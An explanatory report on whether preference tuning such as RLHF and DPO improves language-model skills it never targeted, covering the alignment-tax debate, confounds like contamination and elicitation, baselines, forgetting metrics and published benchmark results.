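# Assessing claims that preference tuning improves capabilities it never targeted

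## What preference tuning trains, and why a gain elsewhere would matter

Preference tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the better ones. They usually want to make the model more helpful, honest or harmless. Some report that the tuned model also does better on tests of mathematics, programming or reading comprehension, skills that nobody set out to improve. These reports are hard to interpret because test scores rise for many reasons, several of which have nothing to do with skill.

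### The order of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from websites, books and code, and learns to predict the next one. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to mention an executive order, John McCain and the governor of Florida. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the right name, but an automatic grader that expects a short answer might mark only Tülu 3's response correct.

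In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. The model learns to imitate those responses token by token, after which it answers an instruction instead of continuing its text. Preference tuning normally starts after SFT. The *starting checkpoint* is the model just before preference tuning begins.

Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a stage in which a program checks whether a maths answer matches the expected one or whether code passes its tests. Developers run it to improve mathematics and coding, so gains in those areas need no special explanation. But because of this stage, a finished model's scores are weak evidence about the effect of preference tuning alone. Lambert credits preference tuning mainly with style, but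 adds in a parenthesis the claim at issue here, that it also brings a "smaller bump in capabilities".

### Preference pairs, RLHF and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, as judged by a person or, very often now, another language model. Lambert's *Lecture 1* gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer mentions "the atmosphere and stuff". The label records which answer won but not why. Here the winner is both more accurate and better written, so a model trained on the pair could learn either quality.

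Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs in two steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out what became the standard recipe. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. The gap between two scores stands for a probability: with equal scores either answer has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of one point makes it 73 percent. The language model then writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically one called PPO, adjusts the language model to maximise

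$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The right-hand term penalizes the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, according to how far the probabilities it gives to answers have moved from those of the starting checkpoint, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

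Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In words, the ideal model takes the starting checkpoint's own probability for each answer and multiplies it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. It is expensive to estimate, since it runs over every possible answer, but the equation can also be solved for the reward, and on subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, a quantity that training pushes down. With $\rho(y)$ as shorthand for the fraction $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the loss is

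$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred (winning) answer, $y_l$ is the rejected (losing) one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The fraction $\rho$ is an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting checkpoint, so it measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since tuning began. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as $\rho$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $\rho$ for the rejected one, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most weight in each update.

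DPO penalizes drift through the fractions and $\beta$, not through a separate term. At the start both fractions equal 1 and $\sigma$ gives one half. To raise that to two thirds, the model has to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of 4 if $\beta$ is 0.5, and by a factor of 1,024 if $\beta$ is 0.1. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to its starting checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing drift in RLHF. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty a model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

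Both methods measure drift only on the prompts in the tuning set, so the limit on drift is looser than it sounds for skills outside the preference data. If those prompts ask for advice and short essays, the formula neither directly limits changes to the model's geometry answers nor rewards getting them right. Tuning still affects those answers, because the same network weights produce every answer. DPO can also cause unplanned changes, because its loss depends only on the gap between two answers. Lambert notes that in practice both can become less likely, with the rejected one falling further, and the lost probability then has to go to text that nobody rated.

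### The tests that recur

Researchers look for side effects on skills with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Seven of them come up repeatedly:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school level to professional law and medicine.
- ARC: multiple-choice science questions from school exams, in an Easy and a Challenge set.
- HellaSwag: a short description of an everyday scene, with four endings from which to pick the most plausible.
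- TruthfulQA: questions that invite a popular misconception as the answer.
- GSM8K: primary-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500: 500 competition problems from a larger collection called MATH.
- HumanEval: 164 short Python programming tasks, with automatic tests of the code.

Unlike gains on the other benchmarks, a better TruthfulQA score is an intended result if developers tuned the model to be honest, because the benchmark tests whether a model repeats misconceptions.

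All seven benchmarks are old for the field, and several are now too easy for the best models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the top MMLU score from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 91.8 percent in late 2024, above the benchmark's estimate of 89.8 percent for human experts. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the best score on record. By that standard, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), newer frontier models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU or MATH-500 scores. A gain on MMLU would hardly show in a model of that class. The 13-billion-parameter model that Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used as a starting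 checkpoint in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* scored only about 55 percent on MMLU, so smaller models can still improve on it.

### Alignment tax and alignment bonus

Preference tuning is one of the main tools of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the reference pages of an online forum on AI risk, defines the tax as the extra cost of making a system aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. The cost can take several forms. Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led OpenAI's safety team, separates a loss of performance from the expense of development and from delay before release. Only the loss of performance concerns test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as a subtraction:

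$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ the model before safety training and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ the model after it. A fall from 60 to 57 is a tax of 3 points. A rise from 60 to 63 is a tax of minus 3, or an alignment bonus, the term that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used when they reported such rises in Anthropic's larger models. One detail of the formula matters a good deal. Its "before" model is the pretrained one, so the difference includes whatever supervised fine-tuning did. A claim about preference tuning alone has to subtract from the starting checkpoint.

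Recent surveys disagree on whether to expect preference tuning to help or harm other abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that tuning for safety and helpfulness usually degrades other abilities, such as factual recall or creativity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more careful and, on this evidence, more persuasive. It notes that the studies behind this idea measure different things under different protocols, and it recommends measuring the trade-off instead of assuming a loss.

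Whether alignment training raises or lowers performance elsewhere matters because developers compete. Leike argues that if an aligned model does worse at a task, customers who care about that task will go to a rival with a less aligned model, and that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he grants that the products differed in other ways. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher cited by LessWrong, sees two ways to deal with a tax, which are to find the will to accept it or to do research that reduces it. Neither would be necessary if alignment training improved performance, since even a company with no interest in safety would have a commercial reason to do it. But safety researchers who improved their methods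 would then also be helping to build more capable systems sooner, which many of them regard as part of the danger.

### The argument over a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, argued that some techniques could make a system more capable by making it more aligned. The usual scale for the alignment tax runs from a loss of all performance to no loss, and the post extended it to include gains. Its leading example was RLHF, which makes the output of frontier models less toxic. Every leading laboratory adopted RLHF, probably to avoid falling behind rather than out of worry about catastrophe. The post also observed that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than its base model. It conceded that RLHF is imperfect and probably won't scale to much stronger systems, and it called for a search for better techniques that laboratories would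 have the same commercial reason to adopt.

A reader objected in the comments that this stretches the idea of a tax. Suppose an agent thinks through the consequences of an action before acting, checking whether it will work, what resources it will use and whether it is ethical. Thinking ahead makes the agent more capable, but the ethical check takes slightly more time, so alignment still carries a small positive tax. A technique that serves both purposes isn't a negative tax on either. The same applies to RLHF, where raters tend to reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. The commenter suggested that telling raters to ignore harmlessness would be more likely to improve capabilities than to reduce them.

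The writers replied that some techniques can be used for either purpose, but that in others, including RLHF, the gain in capability is integral to how the technique works. This doesn't fully answer the objection. Laboratories would be just as enthusiastic about RLHF if all of the benefit came from the helpfulness labels, and the comparison of GPT-4 with its base model reflects every stage after pretraining. It would help to have a second model tuned in the same way, but on the helpfulness labels only. If it matched the first model on mathematics and coding, the harmlessness labels contributed nothing to performance in those areas.

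Other commenters argued that spending on alignment still costs a laboratory something if it could buy the same improvement more cheaply by other means. They also argued that alignment work could raise capabilities on average while a safe version of a very powerful system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The writers accepted this second point. So even a well-established capability gain would tell us less about safety than the phrase "negative tax" suggests.

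### Five explanations for a higher score

All of this assumes the gain is real. Suppose a model scores 52 percent on GSM8K before preference tuning and 57 percent after. Five things, alone or in combination, could explain the increase.

The tuning may have taught the model a new skill, so that it now solves problems it couldn't solve before with any prompt or number of attempts. This is more plausible than it sounds, because collections of preference pairs often contain worked solutions and code, and training a model to prefer a correct solution to a flawed one teaches it a little mathematics. But in that case the skill was partly in the training data, so it is doubtful that the gain was a side effect.

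Alternatively, the tuning may have brought out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. Ivison and colleagues found that their PPO-tuned models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems far more often than their DPO-tuned ones, and suggested that this might explain the better reasoning scores. Lambert sees elicitation as the main role of all training after pretraining. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that shared most of their pretraining. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure elicitation by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a target score. With only a pretrained model, that program could take megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training less than a kilobyte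 was enough. The OLMoE and program-length results both concern post-training as a whole, so they don't show what the preference stage added. The exact solution to the RLHF objective is also consistent with elicitation, since it only reweights answers that the starting checkpoint could already give. But a language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, and raising a correct proof's chance from one in a billion to one in two would barely count as elicitation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, lists the question of new reasoning versus latent ability as an open problem.

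A more modest explanation for a gain is that the tuned model fits the test format better. It may put its final number where the grading program looks for it, or cope better with the template around the question, without knowing any more arithmetic than before. Unlike a gain from eliciting a useful habit, this kind disappears when the tester rewords the question or reads the answers by hand. Formatting can have a large effect on scores. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave models a long prompt that showed a helpful and polite assistant. Scores on a word-prediction test called Lambada dipped slightly, but details of formatting changed those scores much more.

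Contamination means that test questions, their answers or close copies of them got into the training data. They can easily enter through preference data, because its compilers often draw prompts from public collections, which can include benchmarks. A model trained on a GSM8K problem with the right solution marked as the better one may memorize that solution.

The remaining explanation is chance, combined with selection of which results to report. Retraining the same model with the data in a different order shifts its scores a little. A team that saves four versions of a model during tuning and tests each on seven benchmarks has 28 differences. Even if the tuning improved none of these skills, some of the differences will be positive, and one will be the largest. If the abstract reports only that one, readers see a five-point gain without the other 27 comparisons.

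## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim "Alignment training improved reasoning" is hard to refute because almost any set of results fits it. If scores rise on one reasoning test and fall on another, a defender can point to the test where they rose. If the gain doesn't appear in a different model, the defender can say the claim was only about the original one. A testable version specifies in advance the training, the comparison, the skill, how the skill is measured, and which models the claim covers.

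### The five parts

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public collections of preference pairs by running DPO on each with the same settings. Their two main models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, both after the same supervised fine-tuning. One of their results, written out in five parts, looks like this:

- Training: DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs.
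- Compared with: the same model just before DPO.
- Skill: competition mathematics.
- Measured by: the share of correct answers on MATH, with four worked examples in the prompt.
- Models: Llama 3.1 8B.

The claim that the score rose from 12.1 to 18.8 percent is useful because another team could repeat the run and get a different result.

"RLHF" would be too vague a description of the training. *R-Align* (2026) describes tuning the same model, Qwen3-8B, with different reward models. When the reward model had been trained only to pick the better of two answers, the tuned model scored 47.4 on the programming test LiveCodeBench and 58.3 on AIME25, a mathematics competition. When the reward model had also been trained on the reasons for its choices, the scores were 75.4 and 64.2. A reader who saw only the first run might conclude that RLHF badly damages programming ability, while one who saw only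 the second might conclude that it does little harm.

A claim that names the skill only as "reasoning" is too vague to test. Djuhera and colleagues classify ARC Challenge, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR as reasoning benchmarks. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the Llama model gained 2.0 points on ARC Challenge and 1.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult puzzles, but lost 1.3 on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries to solve.

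A benchmark's name doesn't specify what a score measures. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. It uses GSM8K for all three, counting correct answers for the first, how often the model is willing to answer for the second, and how often a program can read the answer in a required layout for the third. A rise in any of these is a "GSM8K improvement", but only the count of correct answers concerns arithmetic.

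The same data can affect two models very differently. One of the five collections, Code-Preference-Pairs, consists entirely of programming problems. DPO on it cut the Llama model's ARC score from 55.0 to 45.1 and left Qwen's almost unchanged, at 59.6 against 59.2. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), on gains from tuning with weak preference data, is a good example of how to report such limits. Its limitations section says that the results rest largely on DPO and a few base models, and leaves other algorithms and larger models to future work.

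### When a skill counts as untargeted

A transfer claim also requires that nobody was training the skill in question. The developers' intentions don't settle this, because a team that wanted a helpful assistant may sincerely say it never aimed at mathematics even though its data trained the model in mathematics. This can happen in at least four ways.

The most obvious explanation for a gain in a supposedly untargeted capability is an ordinary training effect, in which the preference data contain prompts that exercise that capability. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts in five preference collections by task. Mathematics made up 29 percent of ORPO, a general-purpose collection, and 17 percent of TuluDPO, the pairs behind the Tülu 3 models. ORPO also produced the highest score of the five on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, with both Llama and Qwen.

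Labellers can also target a skill by rewarding correct answers. If they judge two solutions to a problem on overall quality, they will usually prefer the correct one, and guidelines that ask for honesty or helpfulness strengthen that preference. This matters most for knowledge tests such as MMLU, because labellers favour accurate answers on nearly every factual prompt.

In RLHF, a language model can pick up a skill from the reward model even when the tuning prompts have nothing to do with that skill. A reward model that has learned from mathematics comparisons to favour careful working may favour it on every kind of prompt. Reward models can also influence DPO, because developers often use them to choose the preference pairs. When Djuhera and colleagues selected UltraMix from the five collections, they kept only pairs in which the preferred answer also scored higher under a separate reward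 model, which had been trained partly on UltraFeedback.

Finally, developers may choose the training settings or data based on test scores. The first version of UltraMix trailed TuluDPO on programming and, with Llama, on MATH. Djuhera and colleagues responded by adding 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, then 3,000 more for instruction following, and scored each version on the same benchmarks. Llama's MATH score went from 21.2 to 22.0 to 23.6. This is a sensible way to build a dataset, and they make no claim of transfer, but the MATH gain can no longer be called untargeted. *Tulu 3* (2024) guards against this problem by holding back a set of tests during development. After comparing results on those tests with results on the ones used in development, its developers concluded that their process had overfitted to MATH "to some extent".

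To call a skill untargeted, a team needs to show what kinds of prompts it used, what it told the labellers, what any reward model was trained on, and which tests it looked at during development. Ruling out one of these as the source of an improvement doesn't rule out the others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on conversations to train an OpenAI model, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and caution. In one version they removed every conversation about health or science, and the model still improved on health evaluations. That rules out health prompts as the cause. But training still rewarded truthful answers, and health evaluations partly measure factual accuracy, so the rewards may still have targeted what the tests measured.

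### A helpfulness dataset, worked through

*UltraFeedback* shows how hard this test is to pass. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) set out to make chat models better at following instructions and more truthful, honest and helpful. They gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities.

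UltraFeedback takes 20,000 of its prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared, and 10,000 from UltraChat, which contains simulated chats. Another 10,000 come from Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions that a language model had made progressively harder. The rest are more like exam questions, and include all of TruthfulQA and a large sample from FLAN, which recasts standard language-processing tasks as instructions, often with a reference answer. About 3,000 of the FLAN prompts come from its "CoT" (chain-of-thought) part, where solutions show their steps. Djuhera and colleagues classify 49.1 percent of UltraFeedback as information seeking, 13.4 percent as coding, 9.8 percent as reasoning and 3.6 percent, or about 2,000 prompts, as mathematics.

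The labels explicitly target correctness. Cui and colleagues define a helpful answer as one that is useful and correct, and GPT-4 also scored truthfulness separately.

A rise on HumanEval after tuning on UltraFeedback isn't a side effect, because thousands of the dataset's comparisons concern code. The data also target GSM8K and MATH, though more lightly, and most of the factual prompts are close to MMLU. TruthfulQA can't be used to test the claim because the data contain the test itself, which is contamination as well as targeting. HellaSwag looks the least related, but someone would have to check the sampled FLAN tasks to be sure.

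Code-Preference-Pairs is a better place to look for transfer to mathematics. Each pair contrasts a working program with explanatory comments and a version with planted bugs. After DPO on it, Llama's MATH score rose from 12.1 to 15.1 and Qwen's from 36.2 to 36.3, which is at best a small effect in one model. The same run raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.2, a much larger gain than UltraFeedback produced even with all the TruthfulQA questions in it. It would be odd if learning to spot bugs had made Llama more truthful while its MMLU and ARC scores fell, so I think it more likely that the training changed how the model chooses among answer options.

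### Three baselines

In the earlier example, a model's GSM8K score rose from 52 to 57 percent during preference tuning. The size and meaning of that gain depend on which model is used for comparison.

If the pretrained model scored 40, the gain over it is 17 points, which shows only that post-training as a whole helped.

The gain is 5 points from the starting checkpoint, but that doesn't show that the preferences caused it. Preference tuning also trains the model on more text, some of it better than anything it saw in fine-tuning. UltraFeedback includes answers by GPT-4, and a smaller model might have gained as much by imitating them.

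A matched control run separates the effect of a particular training ingredient from the effect of further training in general. The control starts from the same checkpoint and gets the same amount of training, but without that ingredient. If a model rises from 52 to 57 with the ingredient and the control reaches 55, then 2 of the 5 points come from the ingredient and 3 from further training. Jagadeesh and colleagues used this design. Their two models had identical data for 95 percent of the computation. For the remaining 5 percent, one received conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour and the other received more of the standard mix. A difference between them therefore depends on both the new conversations and the standard data they replaced.

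A control can also answer an obvious objection to a finding. Thede and colleagues found that DPO disturbed a model's other abilities far less than instruction tuning did, but the two methods used different data. When they repeated the DPO run under matched conditions, the average loss in those abilities hardly changed (2.7 percent against 2.4), compared with 12.7 percent for instruction tuning. The data mix was therefore not the main reason for the difference.

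### What a net score hides

Even with the right baseline, a single score shows only the net effect of gains and losses. Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.4 percent and its instruction following by 0.7 percent, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 percent.

The same thing happens within one test. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) points out that remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, and therefore compares models question by question. *Forgetting* is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it. *Backward transfer* is the share that it answered incorrectly before and correctly after. The change in score is backward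 transfer minus forgetting.

Take a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on which tuning gains 80 answers and loses 60:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The score rises only from 60 to 62 percent, but 140 answers changed. Backward transfer is 8 percent and forgetting is 6 percent.

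Some of these changes are only luck, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many. With $k$ options per question, a guess is wrong $k-1$ times for every time it is right. If $a$ is the accuracy before training, the share of lucky answers is therefore $(1-a)/(k-1)$. With four options, the 400 wrong answers in the example imply about 133 lucky ones, which leaves 467 that the model really knew. To get the share of answers that were lucky before and wrong afterwards, they multiply by the error rate after training, where $b$ is the later accuracy:

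$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}=\frac{0.40\times 0.38}{3}\approx 0.051.$$

The formula for lucky gains is the same, so about 51 of the 60 losses and 51 of the 80 gains could be luck. That leaves 9 real losses and 29 real gains. (Negative results count as zero.) The net gain is still 20 questions, because the correction subtracts the same amount from both sides.

The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. It also assumes that a question the model had to guess before is no more likely than any other to be wrong afterwards. That is doubtful, because a model usually still lacks the answers it lacked before. If tuning taught the model nothing and it guessed again on the same 533 questions, each would go from right to wrong with probability $\tfrac14\times\tfrac34$, and from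 wrong to right with the same probability. That would give about 100 losses and 100 gains, more than the example contains. If the tuned model instead tends to repeat its old guesses, there would be fewer lucky changes than the formula predicts. The corrected figures are therefore rough estimates.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 benchmarks. A few of their corrected totals, in percent of questions, show how much the net change leaves out:

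| Model after training | Compared with | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | its pretrained model | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | its pretrained model | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | its pretrained model | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B | an already tuned model | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| OpenMath2 8B | its pretrained model | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The net changes for Llama Instruct and INTELLECT-2 are both under one point, but Llama changed its answers on a large part of the test, while INTELLECT-2 hardly changed any. Llama's changes also differ by subject. In mathematics it gained 19.3 percent and lost 7.3 percent, while in culture it gained 3.9 percent and lost 25.3 percent. That last figure deserves some caution because the culture category has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

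Across the study, instruction tuning led to low to moderate forgetting, with the clearest gains in mathematics. Training pretrained models on worked reasoning produced larger gains in mathematics and logic. When the starting model was already instruction-tuned, a small amount of reasoning data changed little, and larger amounts had mixed effects that no single factor explained.

A model can forget in this sense without losing knowledge. OpenMath2, a model trained on mathematics, appears to lose 17.1 percent in mathematics and gain only 6.9 percent, which suggests trouble with the answer format. Harmon and colleagues found this problem in several code-trained models, which gave a number instead of the option's letter or put the answer inside Python code. Similarly, they think many of the gains from instruction tuning come from better eliciting what the pretrained model already knew.

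The study compares finished Instruct models with pretrained ones, so we can't tell from it how much of this movement comes from preference tuning. Testing a transfer claim requires making the same count from the starting checkpoint to the tuned model, and again from the starting checkpoint to the control.

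## What published studies show about preference tuning and other skills

Most studies of preference tuning report average scores before and after tuning, without separately counting the questions a model newly gets right and those it newly gets wrong. For some skills, the averages are fairly consistent across studies. Knowledge scores hardly change, and TruthfulQA scores usually rise. Mathematics scores have both risen and fallen by more than ten points, and two studies that used nearly the same recipe got opposite results.

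### The first large tests

Ouyang and colleagues tuned three sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, mainly on requests that customers typed into the company's test page. In nearly half of these, customers asked for a piece of writing. The researchers called the tuned models InstructGPT, and 85 percent of the time, people preferred the largest one's answers over those from GPT-3.

On public language tests the tuned models often did worse than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues used two kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt shows some solved examples first. The few-shot scores of the largest models, out of 100, were:

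| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

SQuAD and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and DROP's often require counting or arithmetic. RTE tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage. The RLHF model scored 14 points lower than the SFT model on SQuAD and about 8 points lower on both DROP and translation.

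HellaSwag is a good example of how the baseline changes the story. Ouyang and colleagues list it among the losses, because the RLHF model scored below GPT-3. In the few-shot test, though, the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF won some of it back. (The SFT column is only roughly the starting checkpoint, since RLHF began from a variant of the SFT model that had also seen some pretraining text.)

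The measured effect of RLHF can depend as much on the prompt as on the baseline. RLHF raised the zero-shot RTE score from 57.0 to 70.4, but it raised the few-shot score by only one point. On HellaSwag, it raised the few-shot score from 74.1 to 75.9 but lowered the zero-shot score from 75.3 to 74.3.

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage. The last column of the table shows the resulting scores, which can't be credited to preference tuning alone because the model also had more pretraining. A stronger penalty on drift worked much less well. On their smallest model, even 100 times the usual penalty didn't undo the losses on SQuAD and DROP, perhaps because the penalty measures drift only on the tuning prompts.

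InstructGPT also seemed better at following instructions in other languages and answering questions about code, although both were rare in its tuning data. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a short program was for, InstructGPT gave a fluent answer that wasn't quite correct, while GPT-3 answered the question properly about half the time. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, not to measure it. They also note that GPT-3 could do such tasks when prompted more carefully, so tuning probably extended the habit of following instructions to these tasks.

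Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. They tuned models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on conversations in which people had picked the more helpful of two replies or, when trying to provoke the model, the more harmful one. They averaged the scores on seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and both ARC sets. The small models' averages fell a lot. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved with zero-shot prompts and stayed level with few-shot prompts. TriviaQA was the only test on which these larger models didn't beat their untuned versions.

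Bai and colleagues give "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether RLHF compromises a large model's capabilities. Their results support that answer better than they support a claim of improvement. If solved examples in the prompt remove the tuned model's advantage, the prompt format may explain part of the zero-shot gain. The baseline was also the raw pretrained model, so the comparison includes the effect of an earlier step, in which Bai and colleagues trained the models to behave as if a prompt describing a helpful assistant were always present.

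The role of model size is also uncertain. Bai and colleagues note that they collected the preference data with 52-billion-parameter models, so the replies in it resembled what a large model would already write. Their multiple-choice prompts also listed the options, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

Their coding experiment is closer to a proper test of transfer. They applied their usual RLHF on conversations, which contained almost no code, to models with extra training on Python. On HumanEval, the smaller models got worse and the larger ones got better. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they tried ten sampling settings and kept the best one each for the tuned and untuned versions. They also allowed up to 100 attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed. The tuned model solved more tasks at every number of attempts. If tuning had only made the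 model repeat its likeliest answer more often, the untuned model should have caught up by 100 attempts.

Bai and colleagues plot these HumanEval results and call the gains modest. Adding a couple of coding examples to the prompt improved the untuned model slightly more than RLHF did. When the prompts contained buggy code, the tuned models did no better than the untuned ones. The gains from RLHF look more like elicitation of existing ability than a new programming skill.

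### Nine methods on four models

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) made a much wider comparison, testing nine tuning methods on four starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of the models, based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, had only had supervised fine-tuning on simulated chats. The other two were the finished Instruct versions that Mistral and Meta had released, which may already have had some preference tuning. All the tuning prompts came from UltraFeedback. For the Instruct setups, each model wrote five new answers to every prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and the worst.

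That makes 36 tuned models, each tested on six benchmarks. Compared with the model that each run started from, the scores moved as follows:

| Test | Runs higher | Same | Lower | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 33 | 0 | 3 | 16.3 | 1.5 |
| ARC | 28 | 1 | 7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| HellaSwag | 28 | 0 | 8 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Winograd | 25 | 1 | 10 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 11 | 0 | 25 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
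| GSM8K | 7 | 0 | 29 | 14.0 | 24.8 |

Winograd tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The rise in TruthfulQA scores is the most consistent result in the table, but UltraFeedback contains that test's questions, so contamination could explain it. Meng and colleagues suggest that the preference data also contain prompts similar to those in ARC and HellaSwag. If so, those gains aren't transfer either.

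An average over the six tests would hide most of the changes in individual scores. DPO on the fine-tuned Llama model lowered the GSM8K score from 46.3 to 38.7, but the average rose from 62.3 to 63.5, mainly because TruthfulQA rose by 8 points and ARC by 4.

The same method can also help one model and hurt another. KTO, which learns from answers individually marked good or bad, raised GSM8K from 28.1 to 38.5 on the fine-tuned Mistral model but lowered it from 68.7 to 57.0 on Llama 3 Instruct. A paper that reported only the Mistral run could claim that preference tuning greatly improves arithmetic. The table has 216 such score changes, enough that a few could look large by chance.

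Meng and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the losses in mathematics, including the training data, the training settings and a mismatch between the chat templates used in training and testing. They discuss in more detail a mechanism that can arise when a right and a wrong solution differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". A method that only widens the gap in probability between the two answers can then make both less likely. An extra term in the loss that rewards imitating the preferred answer should prevent this, and they think such a term is why ORPO largely kept its mathematics scores.

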